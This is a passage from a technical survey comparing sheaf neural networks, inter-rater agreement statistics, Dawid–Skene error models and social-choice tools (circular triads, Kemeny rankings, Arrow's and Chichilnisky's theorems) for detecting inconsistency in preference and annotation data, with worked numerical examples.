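A two-vertex graph shows why this could help. Suppose the vertices belong to different classes and have features 1 and −1. With identity maps, diffusion brings both features to 0, which removes the difference between the classes. If one map reverses the sign, the maps send both features to the same value, so diffusion leaves the features unchanged. *Neural Sheaf Diffusion* proves more generally that, with suitable maps and unlimited depth, sheaf diffusion can separate classes in cases where ordinary graph diffusion cannot.

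This proof shows that useful maps exist, but it does not show that training will find them. Barbero, Bodnar and colleagues (2022) warned in *Sheaf Neural Networks with Connection Laplacians* that learning the maps along with the rest of the network could cause overfitting. They instead calculated orthogonal maps from the data before training.

Depth also causes problems in practice. In *Deep Neural Sheaf Diffusion*, Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026) point out that the Laplacian measures disagreement and diffusion reduces it, so less remains for later layers to use. They replace the Laplacian with a matrix that sums the neighbours' transported features, and make other changes to stabilise training. Their version improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on synthetic tasks that require information from distant vertices. However, its updates no longer measure disagreement, which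 makes them less useful for finding conflicts.

### Do the learned maps matter?

Training sets the maps to whatever helps the network predict labels. Several studies from 2026 tested whether the result is necessary or meaningful.

*Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?* (Liu, 2026) separates two easily confused questions: whether replacing a trained network's maps makes it perform worse, and whether a network trained from the start with simpler maps would perform equally well. Suppose a network's map multiplies a message by −1 and its final layer multiplies the result by −1 again. Replacing the map with the identity reverses every prediction, but a network trained with the identity map would learn +1 in the final layer and make the original predictions.

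Labels also leave much of a map undetermined. Liu proves that if the final layer is linear and fixed, a d × d map can vary in d(d − 1) independent ways without changing any prediction. With eight-dimensional stalks, that is 56 of the map's 64 degrees of freedom.

A network can depend on its learned maps even when the task doesn't require them. In one simulation, eight neighbours observed the same signal, each in a coordinate system that could be rotated, and the network learned one map for each neighbour. When all the coordinate systems were the same, a model trained with identity maps reached 99.9% average accuracy, but replacing learned maps with identity maps after training reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 77.3%. Maps were essential when the rotations were spread evenly around a circle, because the untransformed signals cancelled. Identity maps then did no better than guessing, while learned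 maps reached 99.8%.

Liu then ran both tests on five standard heterophilic benchmarks, using the architecture from *Deep Neural Sheaf Diffusion*. Shuffling the learned maps among edges worsened all 50 trained networks, but retraining results varied by task. The table gives accuracy for Roman-Empire, a graph of words labelled by grammatical role, and AUROC for Minesweeper, a regular grid. AUROC is the chance that a network scores a random positive vertex above a random negative one.

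| Maps used in training | Roman-Empire | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|
| A different full matrix for each end of each edge | .845 | .935 |
| Diagonal matrices that vary by edge | .816 | .938 |
| One pair of maps shared by all edges in a layer | .779 | .948 |
| Identity | .774 | .945 |

On Minesweeper, sharing one pair of maps raised AUROC from .9347 to .9482 and reduced map parameters from 132,096 to 1,024. But inserting identity maps into networks already trained with edge-specific maps lowered AUROC by .371 on average. On Roman-Empire, edge-specific maps beat the best of seven alternatives by 2.87 percentage points. The grammatical roles of the two words connected by an edge explained about half the variation in the transports, so these maps probably capture something about how the words relate.

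The advantage on Roman-Empire depends on the architecture and training settings. With the original neural sheaf diffusion at its standard learning rate, edge-specific maps averaged 69.5% accuracy. Identity maps with extra processing at each vertex averaged 80.4% and scored higher on all ten splits of the data.

Grover and Bourgerie tested whether networks use holonomy. They trained three-layer networks, whose maps were rotations in the plane, to estimate the number of triangles in a graph. Carrying a vector around a triangle takes three steps, so holonomy could in principle help the network recognise triangles. They measured each triangle's twist, the angle between a vector's starting direction and its direction after being carried around the triangle. As the training set grew from 30 to 3,000 graphs, the mean twist rose from 0.02 to 0.78 radians, or from about 1° to 45°.

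The trained networks came to depend on these maps. With 1,000 training graphs, replacing the maps with similar ones that had no twist raised the mean squared error by 1.53, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of roughly 1. Assigning the learned rotations to the wrong edges raised the error slightly more. But across 20 networks, those whose twist had grown more were not more accurate. Networks also developed twist on graphs where they never learned to count triangles. With larger training sets, networks trained with identity maps could outperform those with learned rotations. A simple regression on each vertex's number of neighbours reached an error of 0.053 after training on 30 graphs, while networks with identity maps reached 0.179 after training on 3,000.

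Removing the twist (holonomy) also changed the individual maps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the twist from the effect of the maps in general. More importantly for preference data, twist in a learned sheaf isn't evidence that the sources use incompatible rules, because training can produce twist even when a network without it would perform better.

The training method also affects the learned sheaf. Guadagnuolo and colleagues compared three ways of learning maps and found a different pattern for each. With general matrices and a normalised Laplacian, the learned operator came to resemble the ordinary graph Laplacian locally, but without normalisation it did not. If two such methods produced different results for the same annotators, the difference could come from the methods.

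*Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks* (Fiorini, Coppola and Liò, 2026) tested whether sheaf networks work on graphs or parts of graphs absent from training, as a network would have to when new annotators join. In 1,890 experiments on 14 datasets, the type of restriction map mattered more than any other choice specific to sheaves, and general matrices tended to work best. However, standard components such as normalisation and dropout explained more of the variation in performance than all the sheaf choices together. The networks transferred to new graphs but didn't match the strongest competing methods.

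Given these findings, better predictions after retraining are evidence that a learned map is useful, but not that it correctly describes how two sources use their scales. Liu recommends testing the map's correctness directly, for example by checking whether the transports align new vectors whose true coordinate systems are known. An analyst could run a similar test with annotators by having some of them score responses on a reversed or reordered form and checking whether the learned maps recover the change.

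### Has anyone trained a sheaf network on preferences?

No published sheaf network appears to have been trained to compare annotators' judgments. *Sheaf-MPNN* (Borgi, Severino and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and presents a software library that implements 15 families of sheaf network, but describes no such network. The survey isn't exhaustive, since it omits the closest existing case, a recommender system called *Sheaf4Rec* (2023).

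*Sheaf4Rec* builds a graph of users, items and preference scores. Its layers combine information from connected users and items, and it then scores each item for each user by multiplying their feature vectors. It recommends items to each user in order of score, so, like a reward model, it can't represent preferences that form a cycle. The system predicts what people will like and doesn't test whether their preferences are consistent.

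One of Liu's five benchmarks, Tolokers, comes from interactions between crowd annotators on the Toloka platform. The task is to classify the graph's vertices, not to reconcile judgments about items. Edge-specific maps scored .846 and identity maps .841, a difference that could be chance. Reassigning the learned maps to random edges at every training step gave .849, so matching each map to its own pair of vertices had no visible benefit.

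A study of language models' internal states suggests that knowing which judgments should agree may matter more than learning the maps. Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, joined sentences with the same meaning by edges and looked for features that stayed stable under rewording. Twenty such features beat an existing method at identifying facts in new wordings by an average of 17.1 percentage points across eight models. Replacing the learned maps with random or identity maps preserved most of this gain. Requiring all the paraphrases of a fact to agree, instead of only two at a time, added another 6.5 points. In preference data, the equivalent of a paraphrase could be the same pair of responses shown in the opposite order.

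A sheaf network for annotators would also need a prediction target, and held-out judgments are the natural choice. Xu and colleagues' model of personal deviations predicts these with far simpler rules. Learned maps would have to beat two baselines, that model and a network retrained with identity maps.

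## How do inter-rater agreement statistics compare?

Researchers who collect judgments from several annotators usually check them with an agreement statistic rather than a sheaf-theoretic tool. These statistics compare how often annotators give the same answer with how often they would by chance, but they don't measure whether the answers fit into a ranking. The cyclicity ratio does, because it is the share of the pooled preferences that no set of item scores can explain.

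### What counts as chance

In preference data, each case that annotators judge is a pair of items, and the label they give it is the winner. The observed agreement, A_o, is the share of cases on which two annotators give the same label. It is hard to interpret alone, because two people who toss coins between two labels agree half the time. Many agreement coefficients therefore have the form

```
(A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)
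```

where A_e is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

The coefficients differ in how they model chance agreement. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two annotators label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information. One labels 30 as statements, the other labels 40 as statements, and they agree on 70 of the 100 utterances.

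| Coefficient | What annotators do under chance | Expected agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | use every label equally often | 0.5 | 0.400 |
| Cohen's kappa | keep their own label frequencies | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.540 | 0.348 |
| Fleiss's kappa | all use the pooled label frequencies | 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 | 0.341 |

Fleiss's kappa can handle more than two annotators. Its observed agreement on a case is the share of annotator pairs that agree. Cohen's original kappa handles only two annotators, so analysts sometimes average it over all pairs.

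Krippendorff's alpha uses pooled frequencies too, but works with disagreement:

```
alpha  =  1 − D_o / D_e
```

D_o is the average distance between two answers to the same case, and D_e is the average distance between two answers drawn from anywhere in the dataset. Suppose there are two labels at a distance of 1, which annotators used n₁ and n₂ times, with n answers in total. Then

```
D_e  =  2 n₁ n₂ / (n (n − 1))
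```

To calculate Krippendorff's alpha, the analyst must choose how to measure the distance between two ratings. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which four observers give ratings from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if all differences count equally, but 0.849 if the distance is the squared difference, because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring ratings. The analyst faces the same choice when annotators can call a response "slightly better" or "much better". Alpha can handle missing answers, but it leaves out any case with only one answer.

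### Four small datasets

An analyst can apply these coefficients to preferences among A, B and C by labelling each answer 1 if the item earlier in the alphabet wins and 0 if the later one does. The table compares the coefficients with the cyclicity ratio.

| Data | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss's kappa | Alpha | Cyclicity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original three sources, with one pair each | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined | 1 |
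| Two sources, ranking ABC and CBA | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.67 | undefined |
| Three sources who all prefer A to B, B to C and C to A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Condorcet's voters, ranking ABC, BCA and CAB | 1/3 | −0.17 | −0.35 | −0.20 | 1 |

With three sources, Cohen's kappa is averaged over the pairs of sources. For Condorcet's voters, five of the nine answers are 1 and four are 0, so the expected disagreement D_e is 40/72, or 0.56. The voters split two to one on every pair of items, so two of the three pairs of voters disagree each time, and the observed disagreement D_o is 0.67. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/0.56, or −0.20.

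The cyclicity ratio is 1 in three rows, so it can't distinguish between sources who each contradict themselves, consistent sources who disagree with one another, and sources who never judged the same pair. The ratio also misses the complete disagreement between the two opposite rankings, because their margins cancel.

Agreement statistics, in turn, don't show whether the majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three voters rank the items ABC, ABC and CBA. They split two to one on every pair, so the observed agreement is 1/3, as it is for Condorcet's voters. But the majority preferences form the ranking ABC, and the cyclicity ratio falls from 1 to 1/9, the same as if all three voters had ranked the items ABC. Agreement and transitivity are therefore separate properties, and an analyst has to measure both. Neither measure shows whether a particular source is consistent, which requires a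 statistic calculated from that source's answers alone, such as the coefficient of consistency.

### The same preferences can give a different kappa

Nothing about a preference changes if the analyst writes a pair as "C against A" instead of "A against C", but the label changes from 1 to 0 or the reverse. Doing this for one pair in the table changes several of the coefficients:

- For the two opposite rankings, Cohen's kappa falls from 0 to −0.8. It was 0 because one source's labels were all 1 and the other's were all 0, so chance predicted no agreement either.
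- For the shared cycle, every label becomes 1. Expected agreement is then also 1, and all three coefficients become undefined.
- For Condorcet's voters, alpha falls from −0.20 to −0.33.

The coefficient S doesn't have this problem, because its chance agreement for two labels is always 50%. Artstein and Poesio object that labels nobody uses can inflate it. If annotators agree on 70% of pairs, adding a "tie" button that nobody presses would raise S from 0.40 to 0.55. But S is reasonable for forced choices between two items, where the labels 1 and 0 have no meaning of their own.

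The related prevalence problem occurs when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators compare responses from a strong and a weak model. Each prefers the strong model's response 90% of the time, and their exceptions are independent, so they agree on 82% of pairs. If the strong model's response is always listed first, chance agreement is also 82% and kappa is 0. If the analyst randomises the order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. Both values are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.64 reflects the annotators' agreement that the strong model is generally better, while the 0 reflects their lack of agreement, beyond chance, about which of its responses are worse.

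Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a more extreme example. They calculate that two annotators who are each 90% accurate would have a chance-corrected agreement of −0.053 if 95% of cases belonged to one category. However, they treat 90% accuracy as 90% agreement. With independent errors, the annotators would agree on only 82% of cases, and kappa would be 0.25. That is still low for such accurate annotators, so the objection to kappa still holds.

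Pooling different kinds of cases can instead make agreement look too high. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes four annotators who rated the coherence of a virtual character's replies. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for replies that tried to answer the question, but only 0.097 for evasive replies, which made up about half the data. The annotators raised the overall figure by distinguishing the two kinds of reply, but they could not reliably tell better evasions from worse ones. Similarly, annotators may agree that every response from one model beats every response from another, yet disagree on all other comparisons.

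These problems make fixed thresholds hard to defend. Many computational linguists treat 0.8 as good reliability and 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions, but Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art".

### Estimating each annotator's errors

Kappa and alpha treat every annotator's answer alike. The model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) instead estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of error, even when nobody knows the correct answers. Dawid and Skene developed it for medical records.

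The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every case has one true category. Each category has a prevalence, and each annotator has a table showing how likely they are to give each label for each true category. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess at the true categories, such as the majority labels, and uses it to estimate the annotators' error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each case belongs to each category, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

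Passonneau and Carpenter show how this can overturn a majority. Category 1 has a prevalence of 20% and category 2 has 80%.

| Annotator | Says 1 when the truth is 1 | Says 1 when the truth is 2 | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | 1 |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | 1 |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | 2 |

The model multiplies the prevalence of each category by the probability of each label:

```
Category 1:  0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10  =  0.00975
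Category 2:  0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80  =  0.0768
```

The probability of category 1 is 0.00975 divided by the sum of the two, or 11%, although two of the three annotators chose it. If both categories were equally common, as they should be when an analyst randomises the order of items in each pair, the probability would be 34%, so annotator 3 would still outweigh the other two.

A biased annotator can be useful in this model. Someone who always picks the wrong option on a two-option question is as informative as someone who is always right, provided the model can identify them. The model can't do this if too many annotators are always wrong.

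The model doesn't check transitivity, because it treats the true answer for each pair as unrelated to the others. If three sources all report that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the best fit is that all three have an error rate of zero and the cycle is true. With the original three sources, each answer can be true or false without contradicting any other answer to the same pair, so the model has no basis for estimating their error rates.

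Dawid–Skene also assumes that an annotator's error rate is the same for all cases in a category, which fits preferences poorly because close pairs are harder to judge than clear ones. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative called GLAD, which gives each annotator one ability and each case one difficulty. GLAD has fewer parameters, but it assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, so it can't represent an annotator who favours one label. For ratings, *AGORA* (2026) points out that Dawid–Skene needs K(K − 1) probabilities for each judge on a K-level scale, or 20 on a five-point scale, and that its categories are the wrong model if quality varies continuously.

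### Finding the disagreement

Agreement statistics can locate a conflict if the analyst breaks them down by pair and by source. Suppose sources 1 and 2 rank the items ABC and source 3 ranks them ACB. All three agree on A against B and A against C, and they disagree only on B against C. Sources 1 and 2 agree with each other on all three pairs, and source 3 agrees with each of them on two. HodgeRank is less useful here because it leaves residuals of equal size on all three pairs, and the cyclicity ratio is 0.02, lower than the 1/9 it would be if all three sources agreed.

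| Method | Breakdown by compared pair | Breakdown by annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | observed agreement only | a value for each two annotators |
| Fleiss's kappa and alpha | share of answers that disagree | values for subgroups of annotators |
| Dawid–Skene | probability of each true answer | estimated error rates |
| Cyclicity ratio | residual on each pair | only if calculated separately for each annotator |

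In Artstein's example of a breakdown by annotator, five annotators, A to E, judged computer-generated sentences with an overall alpha of 0.708. The pairs that included E had alphas between 0.593 and 0.697, and the other pairs had alphas between 0.702 and 0.801. Artstein warns that this doesn't make E the worst annotator. E could be right where the others are wrong, like the expert in the earlier coding example who was the only judge to notice the bug.

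The analyst needs several answers to the same pair to break agreement down by pair, whereas HodgeRank requires loops of comparisons. In the earlier example with one recorded margin for each of six pairs, fitting by least absolute deviations identified the single wrong margin, but alpha would have been undefined.

Neither kind of evidence is reliable when judges share a bias. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested whether disagreement within a panel of language models predicts when its majority vote is wrong. On Chatbot Arena data, a panel of 17 models was wrong in 34.3% of cases, according to the benchmark's labels. The table shows how often the panel was wrong in the half of cases that each method rated safest.

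| Method | Errors in the safest half |
|---|---|
| How evenly the votes split | 25.2% |
| Uncertainty in the Dawid–Skene estimate | 22.2% |
| SCUR, the method Ba and colleagues propose | 19.5% |

SCUR also uses the probability that each model assigns to each possible verdict when it answers. It checks whether these probabilities match predictions based on the other judges, and how much the answers depend on conditions such as the order of the two responses. SCUR helps, but the panel is still wrong in nearly a fifth of the cases that SCUR rates safest. Some of these errors may be reasonable differences of taste, since Chatbot Arena records people's preferences.

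### When disagreement is legitimate

All these methods can show where annotators disagree, but not whether they should agree. Dawid–Skene assumes that they should, so it records a minority view as an error. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, instead look for the questions that produce the disagreement. In the task they studied, annotators had to assign each sentence from commercial documents to a single category, such as "performance and efficiency" or "user experience and brand value".

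The researchers broke the categories into nine yes-or-no criteria and asked five language models to apply each one to 4,699 sentences. Where at least one model said yes, the models split three to two in 22.9% of cases for "financial gain" and 38.2% for "mandatory requirement". The wording of the second criterion didn't specify whether a requirement had to be legal, contractual or operational, so clearer instructions might help. The categories also overlapped. Of the sentences that fitted any category, 44.6% fitted at least two, so annotators could agree on everything a sentence said and still choose different categories.

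In a smaller sample, five human experts also had the most trouble separating performance from user experience. They split between the two on 37.5% of the relevant sentences, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the other two pairs of categories. A single kappa for the whole task would not have revealed this. Preference data can be broken down similarly by asking annotators separately which response is more accurate and which is clearer. If they agree on both answers but not on the overall winner, they weigh the criteria differently, and correcting either side would be a mistake.

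Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to measure how much error comes from the task itself. They gave two trained annotators the same instructions as the models on four educational tasks. The annotators' alpha ranged from 0.60 for rating grammar to 0.872 for classifying learning objectives. For each type of error, with a human rate h and a model rate m, they attribute this much of the model's error to the task:

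```
task-driven error  =  h m / (h + m)
```

By this measure, task-driven error differed by less than 1% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 on every task, while the rest of the error was lower for GPT-5. The researchers conclude that better models don't remove the ambiguity in a task.

Much of that stability comes from the formula itself. If the human error rate is 10%, reducing the model's error rate from 40% to 30% changes the estimate only from 8% to 7.5%. A model with no errors would have an estimated task-driven error of zero, so the estimate isn't a lower limit on model error. The formula also doesn't measure whether people and models make errors on the same cases, and shared errors would be better evidence that those cases are ambiguous.

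Differences between groups of annotators can also show that a disagreement has a reason. Artstein describes a study in which people read phrases from medical records, such as "possible early pneumonia", and judged how likely the writer thought the condition was. People with medical training consistently gave higher estimates than those without. Doctors had written the records for other doctors, so Artstein thinks the trained readers were probably closer to the intended meaning. In a panel with more laypeople than doctors, a majority vote would favour the laypeople's interpretation.

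## What do social choice measures and theorems already provide?

Agreement statistics can't detect cycles, but statisticians and voting theorists had simple tools for detecting them long before anyone applied sheaves to rankings. These tools work on the comparison graph, with each edge directed from the winner to the loser.

### Counting circular triads

A circular triad is a set of three items whose comparisons form a cycle. In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting these triads to measure how reliable a judge is. Suppose a source compares every pair of n items without ties, and item i wins s_i comparisons. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, the number of circular triads is

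```
T  =  C(n, 3)  −  sum over items of C(s_i, 2)
```

The formula counts all sets of three and subtracts those without a cycle. A set without a cycle has exactly one item that beats the other two, and item i plays that role in C(s_i, 2) sets. The coefficient of consistency, ζ, compares T with its largest possible value:

```
ζ  =  1 − T / T_max

T_max  =  n(n² − 1)/24  if n is odd,   n(n² − 4)/24  if n is even
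```

Suppose A beats B, C, D and E, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. The items have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so T is 10 − (6 + 1 + 1) = 2. T_max is 5, so ζ is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The two circular triads are {B, C, E} and {B, D, E}.

ζ is hard to compare between datasets of different sizes. Without A, the example has the same two circular triads, but that is the maximum for four items, so ζ is 0. Coin tosses make a quarter of all triads circular on average, which gives an average ζ of 0.75 for three items, 0.5 for five and 0.25 for ten.

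If some pairs have no comparison, *Can LLMs Rank?* estimates ζ from the sets of three items whose pairs were all compared. The estimate is unbiased if the missing pairs are random. It is undefined for the earlier ring of four items, which contains a cycle but no complete set of three. The same paper warns that a consistent source may not be stable. A source that picks a new random ranking for each run and answers accordingly would always have a ζ of 1, so the analyst should also compare rankings between runs.

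*Can LLMs Rank?* describes ζ as a summary of the size of the curl. When every pair has a margin of 1 or −1, the connection is exact, because the curl is then ±3 for a circular triad and ±1 for any other. For complete data, the squared size of HodgeRank's residual is the sum of the squared curls divided by n, so

```
cyclicity ratio  =  (C(n, 3) + 8T) / (n × C(n, 2))
```

In the five-item example, the ratio is 26/50, or 0.52. For a given number of items, ζ and the cyclicity ratio contain the same information. ζ is easier to interpret because it is always 1 for a perfect ranking, but the cyclicity ratio is more useful when margins vary in size or many pairs are missing.

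### The cheapest repair

An analyst who finds a cycle may want to know how few judgments would have to change to remove it. The Kemeny ranking is the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. A minimum feedback arc set is the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle.

Finding a ranking that contradicts the fewest arrows is equivalent to finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. Removing the arrows that contradict a ranking leaves no cycle, because all the remaining arrows point down the ranking. Conversely, if removing a set of arrows leaves no cycle, some ranking agrees with all the remaining arrows, so it contradicts at most the removed ones. When several sources judge a pair, the analyst weights the majority's arrow by the majority's lead in votes and minimises the total weight of the removed arrows.

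Both problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of items. Jiang and colleagues give this as a reason to use least squares instead.

Finding the items involved in cycles is much easier. Two items belong to the same strongly connected component if one can follow arrows from each to the other. An item is therefore in a cycle exactly when its component contains at least one other item. Standard algorithms find all the components in time proportional to the total number of items and arrows. Splitting the items into components also makes the Kemeny problem easier, because every cycle lies within one component and the analyst can repair each component separately.

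The table shows these measures for the original three-source example, the five-item example, and a ten-item example in which a source ranks the items in a consistent order except that the last beats the first.

| | Three sources | Five items | Ten items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular triads | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| ζ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Items in a cycle | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Fewest reversals needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
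| Different ways to do it | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the judgments on ten items all fit one ranking, except that the last item is preferred to the first. Every item is then in a cycle, so the strongly connected component alone doesn't show where the problem is. The smallest set of reversals that removes every cycle does show it, because all eight circular triads include the judgment between the last item and the first and share no other judgment.

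In the three-source example, reversing any one judgment removes the cycle. The resulting rankings are A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, all of which are Kemeny rankings. The smallest repair therefore can't single out a source, for the same reason that HodgeRank left equal residuals on all three pairs. Even a unique smallest repair doesn't prove that the reversed judgment was wrong, since several matching errors can make a correct judgment the one to reverse.

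### What is left for sheaves

These measures reproduce several of the earlier results.

| Sheaf or Hodge result | Equivalent |
|---|---|
| Two sources conflict in the obstruction locus | their combined arrows include a pair in both directions |
| Merging sources gives an empty stalk | some component has more than one item |
| The join of strict rankings ties a group of items | the group is a component |
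| Cyclicity ratio, with a win or loss for every pair | ζ, for a given number of items |

An analyst who has only rankings or wins and losses can therefore get these results without a sheaf. If each arrow is labeled with its source, the analyst can also trace each conflict to the people involved. Arrows from sources that saw different items can go on the same graph, so partial views alone are not a problem.

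Sheaves are more useful when sources don't report comparisons of the same items on the same terms. Restriction maps can represent a rule that +1 from one evaluator matches −1 from another, or that two evaluators discuss only the sum of their scores, which an arrow can't. Merging sources also works for data other than rankings, such as logically connected yes-or-no judgments, provided the analyst can define which combined states are acceptable.

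### The doctrinal paradox

Suppose three judges decide whether a defendant must pay damages. The law requires payment if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q).

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the doctrinal paradox, a majority of judges accepts p and a majority accepts q, but a majority rejects "p and q", even though each judge is consistent. The paradox is a standard example in judgment aggregation, the study of how to combine judgments on logically connected questions. Suppose the law requires a defendant to pay exactly when p and q are both true. The defendant then pays if the court votes on p and q separately and applies the law to the results, but not if it votes directly on the outcome.

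Circular triads don't help here because the judges aren't comparing items. In a sheaf, the logical constraint on the answers determines each judge's stalk. The stalk contains only the four consistent combinations of answers out of the eight possible, and the majority's combination isn't one of them.

The constraint matters even more if three specialists each judge one proposition and answer yes to p, yes to q and no to "p and q". No two specialists judge the same proposition, so comparing them in pairs reveals no inconsistency. The analyst can add a vertex for the constraint, with the four consistent combinations of answers as its stalk. An edge joins this vertex to each specialist, and the restriction map from the vertex to that edge keeps only the answer to the proposition the specialist judged.

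| Combination chosen at the rule vertex | Specialists in conflict with it |
|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | "p and q" |
| yes, no, no | q |
| no, yes, no | p |
| no, no, no | p and q |

Every choice leaves a conflict, so no global section contains the specialists' answers. As in the three-source example, three different repairs each change one answer. The same method detects the cycle in that example if the analyst adds a vertex, joined to all three sources, whose stalk contains the six rankings of A, B and C.

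The sheaf Laplacian can't enforce this constraint directly. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, the answers of judges 2 and 3 are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which add up to (1, 1, 0), the inconsistent majority verdict. Any vector space that contains the four permitted combinations therefore also contains the forbidden one. The analyst has to search the permitted combinations themselves, and with many propositions that search is also NP-hard.

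### Arrow's theorem

The best-known result in social choice theory concerns the rules for combining rankings. A profile is a list with one ranking from each voter, and an aggregation rule turns each profile into a single ranking. Kenneth Arrow considered rules that accept every possible profile and asked for three properties:

- Unanimity: if every voter ranks X above Y, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result's order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y.
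- Non-dictatorship: no single voter's strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule has all three properties if there are at least three items and a finite number of voters.

The Borda count fails independence. In the earlier example, three voters rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the two voters move C to the bottom, A beats B by 8 points to 7, even though no voter has changed their order of A and B. HodgeRank also fails independence because it gives the same order as the Borda count on complete data.

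Majority voting on each pair has all three properties, but Condorcet's voters show that its result may not be a ranking. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) reviews proofs that any rule that has the three properties, and is allowed to return cycles as well as rankings, must return a cycle for at least one profile. In this sense, Arrow's theorem generalises Condorcet's paradox.

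Condorcet's rankings also appear inside a standard proof, which Abramsky (2014) sets out in *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory*. A group is decisive if the result ranks X above Y whenever all its members do and everyone else ranks Y above X. A group that is decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair, and by unanimity the group of all voters is decisive. Now split any decisive group into two parts, V and W, and consider this profile:

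| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| V | B over C over A |
| W | C over A over B |
| Everyone else | A over B over C |

V and W together prefer C to A, so the result ranks C above A. If the result also ranks C above B, then W is decisive, because only W prefers C to B. Otherwise, the result ranks B at least as high as C, and therefore above A. Then V is decisive, because only V prefers B to A. One part of the split group is always decisive, so repeated splitting ends with a single decisive voter. The proof also shows that a decisive group prevails whatever the others prefer, so that voter is a dictator.

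Abramsky then restates independence using restriction maps that drop items, as in the sheaf of rankings. Independence now requires that dropping items before aggregating gives the same result as dropping them afterwards. The Borda example fails this test because counting points and then dropping C leaves B above A, while dropping C first leaves A above B by three votes to two. In category theory, a rule that passes the test is a natural transformation. Abramsky wanted to find structure that Arrow's theorem shares with impossibility results in quantum mechanics, such as those about contextuality.

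Giving up independence allows rules such as Borda and Kemeny when one computer collects all the votes. In a network whose members may crash, combining rankings can be impossible even without independence. In *Distributed Agreement in the Arrovian Framework*, Wood, Mendes and Pulaj require only that working members respect unanimity and end with rankings close to one another. They prove that no procedure can guarantee this if there are enough items, the permitted rankings include certain cyclic patterns, and the final rankings must be closer than a certain bound.

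### The shape of a set of preferences

Graciela Chichilnisky asked a similar question about preferences that vary continuously. Suppose people want to change a response's length and formality, and only the direction of the change matters. Each preference is then a point on a circle. Chichilnisky required a rule for combining these preferences to be unanimous, anonymous (it ignores who holds which preference), and continuous (small changes in preferences never make the result jump).

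Chichilnisky proved that no rule for combining people's directions can be continuous, unanimous and anonymous. Averaging the angles, for example, isn't continuous. If one person's direction is 10° and the other's moves from 359° to 0°, the average jumps from 184.5° to 5°. For two people, the theorem can be proved by counting turns around the circle. If both directions turn once together, unanimity makes the result turn once as well. By continuity, the result must turn the same total number of times if one person's direction turns first and the other's afterwards. By anonymity, each person contributes the same whole number of turns, so the total must be even and can't equal 1.

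A space is contractible if it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. A disc is contractible, but a circle isn't. *Topological social choice* (Lauwers, 1999) states the theorem that Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal proved in 1983 for connected spaces built by gluing together balls, with finitely many in each dimension. On such a space, a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule exists for every number of people if and only if the space is contractible. According to *On the homotopy type of choice spaces* (2018), Shmuel Weinberger later showed that, for spaces built from finitely many balls, such a rule for one fixed number of people is enough to prove the space contractible.

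Yuliy Baryshnikov connected this result to Arrow's theorem in *Unifying impossibility theorems* (1993), by turning rankings into a shape. For three items, the shape has six points, one for each statement such as "A over B". Each ranking makes three of these statements true, so it is a triangle. Neighbouring triangles differ by swapping two adjacent items, and the six form a closed band:

```
ABC – ACB – CAB – CBA – BCA – BAC – back to ABC
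```

The two possible preference cycles correspond to triangles missing at the band's edges, and the band has a hole, as a circle does. Profiles form a larger shape in the same way, with one point for each possible pattern of who prefers A to B, and likewise for the other pairs. Independence ensures that each of these points has a definite result, so the aggregation rule becomes a continuous map from the larger shape to the band.

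As Lauwers explains, the larger shape has one basic loop for each voter. The rule sends voter j's loop around the band a_j times. By unanimity,

```
a_1 + a_2 + ... + a_n  =  1
```

Each a_j can only be 0 or 1, so exactly one voter has a 1, and that voter is the dictator. Anonymity would make all the a_j equal, which is impossible for two or more voters, as on Chichilnisky's circle.

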